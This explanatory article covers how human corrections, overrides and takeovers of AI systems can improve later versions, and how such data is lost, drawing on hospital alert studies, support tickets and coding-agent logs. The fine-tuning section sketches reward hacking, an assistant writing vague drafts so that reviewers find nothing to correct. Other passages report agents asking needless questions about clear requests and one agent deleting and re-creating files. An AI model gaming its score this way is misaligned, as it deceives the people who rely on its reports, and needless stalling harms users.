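# How human interventions on AI systems feed into later updates, and how that data gets lost

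## What human interventions are and how they can change a later version

A human intervention is any act by which a person changes, blocks, stops or takes over what an AI system was doing. For example, an accountant might correct a figure that software misread from a client's papers, or a programmer might halt a coding assistant halfway through a task. The reviewer is the person in a position to intervene, who may be an employee, an outside expert or the user.

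By itself, an intervention settles one case and leaves the system unchanged. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as an exceptional and temporary adjustment, and calls a lasting change to the system a reconfiguration. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob for extra water. Someone turns the knob for one cup, and the next person finds the usual setting. If nearly everybody turns it, the preset amount is probably wrong and somebody should change it. Noticing such a pattern and making the change is easy with a coffee machine, but with an AI system it takes records, interpretation and engineering work.

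In an invented example, the refund case, an online shop uses an AI assistant to draft replies to customers. A customer wants her money back for headphones she bought 41 days ago, but the shop allows refunds for only 30 days. The assistant drafts a reply promising the full $80. The employee who checks the drafts deletes it and writes that the refund period has ended but the warranty still covers a repair. This customer gets the right answer, but the assistant may well write the same wrong draft for the next customer who asks the same question.

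### Kinds of intervention

Interventions differ in how much they reveal about what the system should have done. A **stop** reveals least. The person halts the system, and all that anyone can infer is that carrying on looked worse than doing nothing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave this a mathematical form for robots. They treat each human reaction as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less reliably in line with what he or she wants. Someone standing beside an off switch has two options, to press it or to leave it alone, and the probability of a press is

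P(off) = exp(β·R(halted)) / [exp(β·R(halted)) + exp(β·R(continued))]

Here R is the value of a course of behaviour to the person, "halted" is what the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and "continued" is what it was about to do. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is very large, a press implies only that R(halted) ≥ R(continued). Many other continuations would have been better than standing still.

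An **edited output** is the system's own product with a person's changes in it, such as a rewritten reply or a new figure on a form. The inequality is now R(edited) ≥ R(original), so the developer gets a better output along with evidence of the fault. If the employee in the refund case had only blocked the draft, the developer would know that sending nothing was better than sending it. With the rewritten reply, the developer can also see that the refund period mattered and that the reply should have offered the warranty. An override is an intervention that rejects or replaces the system's output or decision. A correction is an override that also supplies, or states, what the system should have done.

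A **rejected approval** can be either. Many agents (AI systems that act through tools, for instance by sending mail or changing a database) pause before certain actions and wait for a person. LangChain's *Human in the loop* documents one such pause, in which the reviewer can approve the action, edit it, reject it with feedback or, if the agent has asked a question, answer it. A bare rejection shows that the action was unacceptable in that case, and a reason makes it much more informative. In Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback*, a training module about a fictional retailer, the reviewer picks a reason such as "insufficient context" from a short menu, which takes three seconds by Microsoft's estimate. The reviewer can also add a comment on which policy the agent got wrong.

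In a **takeover**, the person does the work for a while. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each doing 20 web tasks with a browsing agent. Some participants stepped in early and consistently gave control back, while others stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves. A takeover produces a sequence of human actions that starts from the situation the system had reached. *OopsieRecover* (2026), a study of robots, splits the recording at the takeover. It uses the last few steps before that point as evidence of the failing behaviour, and the steps under human control as the preferred way to continue.

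An **escalation** moves a case to someone with more authority or knowledge. It shows that the system or the first reviewer could not or should not settle the case. The right answer emerges only later, when that person deals with it.

A **spoken correction** is an objection in words, aloud or typed, after which the system tries again. Such corrections are very common with coding agents. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in words in 45.7%. Baumann and colleagues sort the pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. These differ in how useful they are for fixing the agent, since a failure report may contain only a symptom. Even a clear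 instruction can leave several options open. Jeon and colleagues model "Do not go over the water" as standing for a range of routes, any of which the speaker might have had in mind.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared types of feedback in a small simulated environment. With five pieces of feedback of a single type, full demonstrations of the task ruled out the most possible accounts of the person's wishes, corrections ruled out fewer, and emergency stops ruled out the fewest. With unlimited feedback, demonstrations no longer led, but stops still came last.

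A more direct measurement comes from a language-model agent. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested their company's memory system on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent attempted each task four times and, with the memory system, could write a lesson into a searchable store after every attempt. It could search the bank's policy documents in every condition. Without the store, it succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. With the store, the rate rose to 10.3% when the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. When it also received the right sequence of actions after each failure, the rate reached 17.0%, and the number of tasks it solved at least once went from 13 to 32. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is large, though each condition ran only once and the automatic grader never erred, whereas feedback in a real office can be wrong.

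### The path from an intervention to a later version

The bank agent improved because the experimenters had given it a store and a routine for filling it. Without something similar, a deployed model does not learn from corrections. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, which stay the same while people use it. An objection can influence the rest of a conversation because it is part of the text in front of the model, but it does not carry over to the next conversation.

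Tablan and colleagues list three reasons for companies to leave a model's weights unchanged: training equipment is expensive, the model may lose old abilities as it gains new ones, and every update requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks. Freezing the weights predates language-model agents. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems that keep learning while in use, describes the same practice in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from a score. Developers train the system beforehand and then freeze it, even where the score would still be available afterwards. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) write in *Human Interventions as Labels* that "mostly nothing" happens to interventions on today's agents.

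For an intervention to change a later version, somebody has to build a path with six steps.

1. **Record.** Software stores an intervention record: what the system proposed, what the person did, and in what context. It helps to keep the trace as well, which is the stored sequence of inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs that led to the result. A ticket, an entry in a work queue that closes once someone has resolved the case, need contain neither.
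2. **Interpret.** Someone works out whether the system erred, and how. In the refund case the assistant may have misread the policy, found an outdated copy of it or had the wrong purchase date. Or the draft was fine and the employee was mistaken.
3. **Group.** Similar cases go together, so that one odd refund does not get the same attention as two hundred.
4. **Choose a remedy.** An outdated policy document calls for a new document, and no amount of training will replace it.
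5. **Change the system.** Developers make the change and prepare a new version.
6. **Check the effect.** Before release, the new version runs against an evaluation set, a fixed collection of cases with known good answers. After release, someone looks at whether reviewers still have to step in for the same reason.

A tuning cycle is one round of changing a deployed system's training, prompts, rules, code or procedures and releasing the result. The length of a cycle varies widely. *Agent-in-the-Loop* describes a customer-support system in which employees indicate, during live work, which of two draft replies they prefer, whether they used it and why, and what knowledge was missing. Retraining cycles went from months to weeks when these signals fed directly into updates.

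*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes tax software that goes through all six steps. OpenAI and the investment company Thrive Holdings built it for a network of accounting firms, where it processed 7,000 returns in one season. At first, accountants could correct its entries, but the software did not store enough context to show why a value had changed. Engineers had to ask whether the change meant a misread document, an unsupported form or the normal course of the work. The developers then made the software record what it had proposed, what the accountant had changed and what went into the filed return. Accountants helped separate real errors from preferences and figures carried over from the previous year.

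Repeated differences formed groups. In one of the company's examples, the software kept missing the field for the number of days an owner had rented out a property at a fair price, and accountants kept filling it in. A group like this became a set of test cases. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, searched the code for the cause, proposed a fix, and reran the new tests along with broader ones to check whether anything else had broken. Engineers decided what to release.

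At launch, 25% of returns had at least 75% of their fields right, and within six weeks 86% did. The builders reported these figures themselves, and the improvement reflects everything that changed in those weeks, so the figures don't show how much corrections contributed. The account does show that an accountant's correction has to pass through many steps before it improves the product. A failure at any step, such as a ticket closed with no draft attached, is enough to leave the next version unchanged.

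### Where a change can land

A remedy can go into four places. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) distinguishes three of them: the model, the "harness" of code, tools and standing instructions around it, and the additional context, or memory, that configures it for a particular user or organisation. The fourth is the people who work with the system. Herrmann treats intervention as organisational practice as much as technology, and an organisation can respond to a series of overrides without changing its software.

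**Model weights.** Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The shop could collect several hundred replies that employees had rewritten and train the assistant to produce replies like them. It would matter whether the original drafts came from the version being trained, which would make them on-policy data, or from an earlier one, such as last year's model. Training on a score instead of examples risks reward hacking, in which the model raises the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. If the shop scored its assistant on how rarely employees edited a draft, the assistant might end up writing drafts so vague that employees found nothing to correct.

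Interventions can be saved as **stored rules or memory** that the agent looks up, without changing its weights. Tablan and colleagues had their agent write each lesson as a situation and a response. For the refund case, the rule might be "When a customer asks for a refund after 30 days, decline it and offer the warranty."

**Surrounding software and prompts.** A prompt is the written instructions the model receives with each task. Microsoft's fictional retailer also has a refund problem, because its agent pays back the list price to customers who bought at a discount. The fix is to state explicitly in the prompt that the agent should refund the amount actually paid, and to add a discounted purchase to the test cases. The invented shop could go further and use ordinary code to compare the dates and block any promise of a late refund.

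A fault that seems to come from the model can lie in the software around it. Zavattari and colleagues found that three models, in a small test environment, kept asking users a question they had already answered, at rates of 45% to 67%. The fault disappeared without retraining when the surrounding software showed the agent its own previous question.

**Human procedures.** The shop might require a second employee to approve every refund. It might also decide to change the 30-day limit if its staff keep granting refunds in the fifth week. Herrmann adds that a lasting change affects colleagues who never asked for it and count on the system behaving as usual, so people with the relevant expertise should agree to it first and the users should hear about it.

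### Why the data is valued

Interventions come from real use. Baumann and colleagues complain that most tests for coding agents use curated problems with complete instructions. In their logs, developers refine what they want over many turns, and ask the agent to explain existing code more often than to write new code. The data also takes comparatively little extra work to produce, because people make the corrections as part of their jobs. An accountant, for example, has to correct a tax return in any case.

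An intervention also helps locate the failure. A poor rating at the end of a fifty-step task doesn't show which step went wrong, while a takeover at step twelve suggests that the problem arose in the few steps before it. Zavattari and colleagues used such markers to study five models that asked needless questions about clear requests. They compared the models' internal activity at moments that called for an intervention with their activity at moments that did not. By adjusting that activity at a single point, they turned between 72% and 100% of the needless questions in held-out test cases into correct actions. A rule-based program stood in for the human supervisor, though people who judged a sample without seeing the program's decisions mostly agreed with them.

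Real interventions are noisy labels, because people also step in when the system has made no mistake, and they make mistakes of their own. In *Q-OIL* (2026), participants took over from robots that seemed slow and then steered them less than optimally. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), some people interrupted Claude Code because they wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

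## How intervention data is lost

A reviewer who corrects an AI system often has a customer or patient waiting, and makes the correction mainly to help that person. If the case came in as a ticket, the reviewer's job ends when the ticket closes. Finding out why the system went wrong is a separate job that may not be assigned to anyone.

### Closing a case and finding its cause

Many IT departments follow ITIL, a set of guidelines for running IT services, which separates incident management from problem management. In the ITIL definition that the software vendor InvGate quotes, an **incident** is an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. A **problem** is the cause of one or more incidents and is usually unknown at first. Incident management restores the service, while problem management looks for the cause and removes it.

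*Problem Management Process Training*, a course for IT staff at the University of California, San Francisco, tells them to ask one question about an incident: "Can my customer now work?" If the answer is yes, they should close the incident and, "if appropriate", open a separate problem record. In the course's example, several people get an error message when they open a clinical application. The support team restarts it, which clears the message and ends the incident. The team then opens a problem record, finds that the server had too little bandwidth, and replaces the hardware. The course warns staff not to keep the incident open while they search for the cause, because that would hurt their incident statistics.

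Separating the fix from the investigation makes sense, since nobody should have to wait for an investigation before getting back to work. But the organisation can then learn from an incident only if someone opens the second record. UCSF requires that record only for major outages of critical or high priority, and recommends it for recurring incidents. The wrong refund draft would never meet the requirement, because nothing broke down and the employee fixed it in a minute. Two hundred such drafts might justify an investigation, but each is handled and closed separately. The employee who rewrites the same kind of draft every day is providing what UCSF's course calls a workaround, a measure that reduces the impact of a fault without removing it.

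Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, measured how rarely busy people address the causes of the problems they encounter. They watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and saw 194 failures, mostly missing supplies, broken equipment and wrong or absent information. For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One night-shift nurse ran out of clean linen, took several sets from another unit, and didn't tell anyone responsible for linen.

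Tucker and Edmondson counted a response as dealing with a cause even if it only drew someone's attention to the problem. Only 7% of responses met this standard. In one of these, a nurse rang the manager of another unit about a specialised bed that had ended up on the wrong ward, and began by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble. Most of the hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, so bad staff can't explain the result. Seven of the nine nurses interviewed said they felt gratified when they found a way around an obstacle.

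*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025), by a team at Amazon Web Services, describes engineers who were supposed to update their runbook, the written instructions for handling faults, after each incident. Nobody enforced this, and live faults took priority. The team tried to have software do this work, first adding an AI agent that posted an assessment on every new ticket. In a second phase, closing a ticket triggered a review. The agent compared its first assessment with what the engineer had done, treated the difference as a gap in the runbook, and suggested an edit.

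The system handled 232 tickets over the two phases, at a mean cost of about one cent each. The runbook grew, but engineers made fewer updates than there were tickets (28 updates for 77 tickets in the first phase), and the number of updates did not rise and fall with the number of tickets. One fault can produce several tickets, and there was no comparison team, so it's hard to tell how many lessons the extra step preserved. The design is still instructive because closing a ticket starts the review.

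Information can disappear at seven points, which come below in roughly the order in which a case reaches them.

### Never recorded

Users make most of their objections outside the channels where a company looks for feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. Each response had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which the developers used in about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers had a language model read what the developers typed next, and it found a negative reaction in about 7% of turns. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's label matched theirs for 85% of the negative messages. A team that looked only at the buttons would have missed at least nine in ten of the negative reactions.

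Nam and colleagues attribute this to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) identifies four further barriers among users of conversational agents: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. For example, someone who can't check an answer can hardly explain what is wrong with it. Users gave better feedback when the interface helped them overcome these barriers.

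The best-documented case of lost interventions comes from hospitals. Their electronic record systems show an alert when, for example, a doctor orders a drug the patient may be allergic to, and the doctor can follow the alert or override it. The alerts in the studies below come mostly from hand-written rules rather than machine learning, but the data has the same form, with the software's proposal, a person's rejection, and sometimes a reason.

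*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) reports on two US hospital groups that collected feedback on their alerts. At Mass General Brigham in Boston, alerts appeared 21.3 million times between January 2019 and June 2022, each with a smiling, a neutral and a frowning face for staff to click. Staff clicked a face 0.03% of the time. They typed a comment while overriding an alert 1.8% of the time, and Rubins and colleagues suggest this rate may be higher because the comment box is part of the normal workflow.

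### Overwritten by the correction

If the employee in the refund case types over the assistant's draft, the shop keeps only the corrected reply and loses the draft's promise of $80. A developer who reads the reply later can't tell that the assistant made a mistake, let alone what it was, because a corrected reply looks just like a draft that was right from the start. The tax software described earlier, which at first kept too little context, had a milder form of this problem. The review that D'Antonio and Xie built works only because the agent's first assessment stays on the ticket as a comment. The argument for keeping the original rests on logic, and none of these studies measured how often companies lose it.

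### No link to the trace or the version

A stored objection is of little use if nobody can find out what it referred to. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co, a thumbs-down saved as a time, a user number and a score can only change a satisfaction figure, but an engineer can replay the case if the thumbs-down is saved with the user's input, the conversation so far, the versions of the prompt and the model, the documents and tools the agent used, and the rejected output.

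The blog offers no data, but the experience of the two hospital groups is consistent with its claim. Rubins and colleagues' teams don't investigate a frowning face without a comment, because the user may have objected to the alert or may dislike the whole record system. When someone does leave a comment, the feedback link automatically identifies the alert and the patient encounter, so the user doesn't have to describe them.

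The version matters because a system can change before anyone reads the complaints about it. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) investigated angry remarks about an alert that recommended beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, for patients already taking one. The hospital's staff had already changed the rule by then. Without a date or version number, a developer could spend a day looking for a fault that no longer exists, or assume that an old fix had dealt with a new fault.

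### Reasons left blank or meaningless

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined records from two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Between June 2015 and December 2017, doctors there overrode 4.2 million medication alerts, 95.2% of all that appeared. The software made them choose a reason from a menu. The most common choice, at 43.3% of overrides, was "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Another 37.7% were recorded as "No Overridden Reason Selected", which was also a menu option. Together, these two entries left 81% of overrides unexplained.

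A box for free text followed the menu. It holds 13,461 entries, about 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries are nonsensical, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Free text was also scarce in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a smaller US study of primary care. Providers explained their decision in their own words in only 18 of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts.

Ordinary support tickets can be just as uninformative. Kelli Abbott of the ticketing company ServiceNow gives the example of a ticket titled "Printer broken" with the description "Fixed it" and no notes on the resolution. In *Why your ITSM agents are closing tickets fast*, she recommends that the software block agents from closing a ticket without such notes and require a description of at least 200 characters. She promises large gains from these rules but gives no supporting data.

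The Riyadh records are a reason for doubt, since doctors can fill in a compulsory field without explaining their decision. Workload may have contributed. On the wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered, and a doctor who has to dismiss about three alerts per drug has little time to write about each.

### Stored but unread

Even clear comments can go unread. At Partners HealthCare, the hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, the comment field on alerts existed for audits, but staff wrote in it as if someone were reading: "He is on beta blocker!", or just "you are stupid". The group discovered the value of these comments by chance, when a student researcher, Dinesh Banjara, was reviewing overrides and noticed how much frustration some comments expressed. A first look at a few rules showed that some were broken and that the comments helped explain why.

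Aaron and colleagues then reviewed the rules systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of those drew ten or more comments. For each of the 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments, 4,868 in all, and checked them against the rule's logic and the patients' records. A second reviewer went over the findings. They called a rule broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic. They called it improvable if it had followed its logic but had at least once failed to account for an important fact in the patient's chart.

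Of the 120 rules examined, 62 were broken, 13 were improvable and 45 were not broken. The 75 broken or improvable rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of all 282. One misfire was enough to class a rule as broken, so the result does not mean that a quarter of all alerts were wrong. Nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those were probably broken too.

Hospitals with less time might want to know which rules to check first, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking them. The area under the curve in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. A random order would score 0.5 and put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20.

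| Rules ranked by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments containing "cranky" words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments flagged by a trained classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The frequency of comments was no guide. A simple list of irritated expressions did almost as well as the classifier trained on hand-labelled comments. The group didn't need to filter in the end, because the comments averaged 25 characters and its staff could read every one. They now receive a daily email of the previous day's comments in which the cranky ones stand out.

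Rubins and colleagues estimate that reading everything takes an hour per working day at Mass General Brigham, plus half an hour for cases that need a closer look. They doubt that hospitals with fewer resources could do the same.

A language model might reduce the work of reading the comments. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, where staff wrote 85,886 comments in a year, an average of 239 per alert. Vanderbilt was the other hospital group in Rubins and colleagues' report and already had people checking comments daily, so it probably needed an overview of each alert more than another reader. Liu and colleagues chose eight alerts with 3,919 comments and had two physicians and OpenAI's GPT-4 each summarise the reasons for overriding them. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without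 knowing who or what had written them.

GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness, against 2.7 for the physicians'. Clarity and accuracy were about equal. Liu and colleagues also claim an advantage in usefulness in their abstract, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the difference was not significant at the threshold they had set (P = .011 against .01). The experts found no invented content. The experiment ended with the ratings, so it did not test whether anyone would have fixed more alerts with the summaries. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, and the summarising itself is unlikely to be the obstacle today.

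### Owned by a team that cannot change the system

Even when somebody reads a comment, that person may not be able to act on it. The shop's support manager can see that refund drafts keep going wrong, but if the assistant comes from an outside supplier, the manager can't change its prompt, let alone its weights. An article on tianpan.co argues, also from experience, that divided responsibility is the main reason companies fail to learn from users' reactions. Platform engineers store the traces, interface designers add the buttons, data scientists group the failures, and product engineers make the fixes. No one is responsible for the whole process, and the work loses out to new features because its benefit is the absence of failures.

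*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding bad alerts among the roughly 1,500 that interrupted staff at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital system. The researchers ranked the alerts by number of overrides and plotted how the numbers changed from January to June 2023. They then showed the worst ones to a panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff, and interviewed smaller groups about an alert that the panel could not explain. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides had been steady for eight of these alerts and had risen sharply for the other three.

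The alert that puzzled the panel warns staff when a patient's isolation precautions don't match the patient's infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site. The technical group checked the logic and found no error or recent change. People who worked with the alert explained the rise. The hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time. The alert was originally for infection-control administrators, but a later change made it also interrupt bedside nurses, who considered the matter outside their job. Many of the nurses were also new. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended restricting the alert to the administrators and making it silent, but they don't report the number of overrides after any change.

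The nurses could override the alert but not redesign it, and the technical staff had no reason to suspect a problem because the code worked. Al Wahsh and colleagues also found it unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for an alert once it was in use, and they recommend giving each one a permanent owner. Even an owner couldn't turn off some alerts just because staff disliked them, since about half of the interruptions came from alerts that existed for regulatory or compliance reasons.

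### Deleted

LangSmith, a LangChain product that stores traces, keeps a new trace for 14 days unless someone changes the setting. It then permanently deletes the trace, and according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?*, the company's support staff can't restore it. A team that reviewed its corrections once a month would find about half of the traces missing.

LangChain's *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?* explains that adding feedback to a trace extends its retention to 400 days by default, although administrators can switch this off. This safeguard helps only if the correction is recorded in LangSmith. An employee who rewrites the refund reply in a mail program adds no feedback there, so the trace of the failed draft expires along with the traces of successful drafts.

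Engineers can also copy a case's input and output into a dataset, which LangSmith keeps indefinitely. In Langfuse, a similar product, the saved item also remains after the trace is deleted, but according to Langfuse's *Data Retention*, saving it does not protect the trace from deletion. A team may then still have the wrong answer but not the steps that led to it. Data can also be lost later, when a filter discards examples before training or when privacy law requires a company to delete them.

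### What the loss costs

The most obvious harm from losing this data is that the error continues. One of the broken rules in *Cranky comments* warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. Staff had complained about this in their comments. After the hospital corrected the rule, the alert fell from 977 appearances a week to 474, so clinicians had been dismissing about 500 needless warnings a week. But correcting another rule, which called for blood tests for patients who were only using cyclosporine eye drops, made no significant difference to the number of alerts.

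The same error can also recur elsewhere if a team corrects only one rule. The beta-blocker alert in *Cranky comments* had omitted carvedilol because the drug database listed it in a separate class. Rubins and colleagues describe a different alert, for anaesthetists before heart surgery, whose list of beta blockers also lacked carvedilol. A user overrode it, commenting that the patient had "already received beta blocker". Someone on the team followed this up and added the drug, and the alert's firing rate fell by 97%.

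Slow feedback channels also let faults continue for longer. At one hospital group described by Rubins and colleagues, a programming error made a specialised anaesthesia alert appear for every adult patient. Complaints through the feedback faces arrived within minutes, and the team corrected the alert within four hours, by which time it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. The help desk eventually received reports of the fault too, but Rubins and colleagues say that waiting for them would have taken hours or an entire day.

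Reviewers also repeat work. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures their hospitals could have prevented. That figure covers problems with linen and missing medication, so it cannot be used to estimate the time lost by people who review AI output. The studies of overrides did not measure the time staff spent on repeated corrections.

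Reviewers may stop giving reasons when nothing changes, but the evidence is thin. The empty entries in Riyadh fit this explanation but could equally be due to overwork, and Alsaidan and colleagues did not ask doctors why they left them blank. Rubins and colleagues noticed that users were often grateful for a reply and went on to mention other faults, which is encouraging but anecdotal. Some users may leave altogether. In Nam and colleagues' logs, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15).

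*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes what happened when developers did act on feedback about an AI agent built into a hospital's patient records. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December. This drop could mean that the agent improved, but there were only 107 entries altogether, all from clinicians who chose to write, and the share of error reports can also fall because more people send praise.

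### Are most overrides worth keeping?

A hospital manager might reply that most of this data is not worth keeping. Many overrides reveal no fault. In Alsaidan and colleagues' study, two assessors reviewed 307 overrides and found that 79.5% were appropriate and that 80.1% of the alerts had followed their rules. In most cases, the software did what its designers intended and the doctor was right to ignore it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from 2026, lists innocent explanations for overrides, such as a duplicate message, a known exception or awkward timing.

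The reasons people record for overriding an alert often have more to do with the patient than with the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a single alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 88% of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Rubins and colleagues sorted 200 comments from their two hospital groups and found that 22% described a clinical exception and 10% only supplied the information required by the alert. Another 19% reported an alert that had fired wrongly, and 14% came from people who should not have received the alert. Storing comments also carries risks, because some staff had typed their passwords into the comment box.

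Even justified overrides can expose a bad rule when there are enough of them. This weakens the case for discarding them unexamined, though the reply is right that nobody needs to study every one. In Riyadh, 80% of the alerts were warnings about duplicate drugs. The assessors checked 37 overrides of these warnings and approved 32. A warning that doctors are right to dismiss nearly nine times out of ten probably needs narrower conditions, and counting the overrides and checking a modest sample is enough to find that out. LangChain similarly suggests keeping all traces that contain errors and a random tenth of the rest.

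It is also hard to tell from an override's wording whether it is worthless. The comment that a patient had "already received beta blocker" reads like a routine exception, and a filter that kept only complaints would probably have dropped it. Someone recognised it as a fault report only after opening the patient's chart, seeing two doses of carvedilol, and checking the drug against the alert's list.

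## Recording an intervention so that it can be used later

An engineer who reads about the wrong refund draft a month later needs as much context as the person who followed up on the beta-blocker comment. The table shows a usable intervention record with eleven fields, filled in for the refund case with invented details.

| Field | Entry in the refund case | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and context | Customer's message; headphones, $80, bought 3 September; the returns policy as the assistant retrieved it (30 days) | Nobody can rerun the case or see which facts the assistant had |
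| Model and prompt version | Model release of 1 August; prompt 12; default settings | Nobody can tell which change caused the fault, or whether a later one removed it |
| Proposed output | Draft promising the full $80 | A test or training set has no example of the error |
| Final output | Reply declining the refund and offering a warranty repair | Developers know what to avoid but not what to produce |
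| Type of intervention | Correction | A stop counts the same as a rewrite, although it reveals much less |
| Reason | Menu: "policy misapplied"; comment: "Day 41, limit is 30" | A fault looks the same as a matter of taste, and grouping by cause is guesswork |
| Reviewer role | Support employee; may apply the policy but not grant exceptions | Nobody can decide between two reviewers who disagree |
| Time | 14 October, 10:42 | Nobody can match the case to the policy in force that day, or compare the weeks before and after a release |
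| Trace identifier | Number of the run that produced the draft | Engineers cannot find the steps between question and draft |
| Later outcome | 21 October: headphones in for repair, no complaint | Nobody can check whether the employee was right |
| Permitted uses | Tests and error counts; training only without the customer's details | The team has to leave the case out or risk misusing it |

The ticket would usually just say, "Refund request, headphones. Replied to customer. Closed." That is enough for counting refund requests. With the full record, an engineer can see that the assistant had the current policy and the right purchase date, which rules out two of the possible causes. The engineer can also turn the case into a test without tracking down the employee to ask what happened.

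Most of this takes no effort from the employee, because the software already has the time, the versions and the identity of whoever is logged in. Existing products have fields for much of it. In LangChain's LangSmith, each piece of feedback has a run identifier, a score, a comment, a correction and a source. *Corrected Outputs for Traces and Observations* (Marlies, 2026) describes a field for the corrected output that Langfuse added in January 2026. The correction appears beside the original in the trace, with the differences highlighted, and a team can export both. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, defines shared names for items such as the messages a model received.

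The later outcome is easy to leave out because it doesn't exist yet when the ticket closes. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* examined an emergency department in Korea whose database held neither the reasons for overrides nor their results, so the researchers could count the overrides but not determine whether they were clinically appropriate. In the refund case, a manager might grant the refund a day later, which would make the employee's reply a doubtful example to train on. The shop can only know this if staff can still add to the record after the ticket closes.

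### Versions, settings and hardware

A model's name does not fully identify what produced an output. In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes this to three faults in the systems that run the models. One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, at first 0.8% of those for Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped the same day, but the company had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users had not submitted as feedback.

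OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex after it released the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. Neither employees' own use of Codex nor the main product metrics immediately showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated. The team first rebuilt Codex's feedback command so that users picked one of four options (bug, good result, bad result, other) and could add free text. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation through the company's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. With internal tools for looking up this information, they began to sort through more than 100 issues a day.

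The team also reduced the number of things that could differ between reports. It moved all employees onto the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off.

The investigation found several small faults and no single large one. Many users had complained about compaction, in which Codex summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell as a session went through more compactions. In other reports, the agent deleted and re-created a file when an edit failed, which is risky if something interrupts it between the two steps. A software bug caused some answers to switch language mid-sentence, and the team estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

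OpenAI also found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. Tibo attributes that finding to tests on each type of hardware, with some support from an analysis of when users kept coming back. So being able to trace reports clearly sped up the investigation, but his account does not show that it revealed the hardware problem.

A model's settings can matter as much as the servers it runs on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes from March and April 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour, and added a prompt instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline in quality. None of them altered the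 model's weights, so a record with only the model's name would have looked the same before and after each change.

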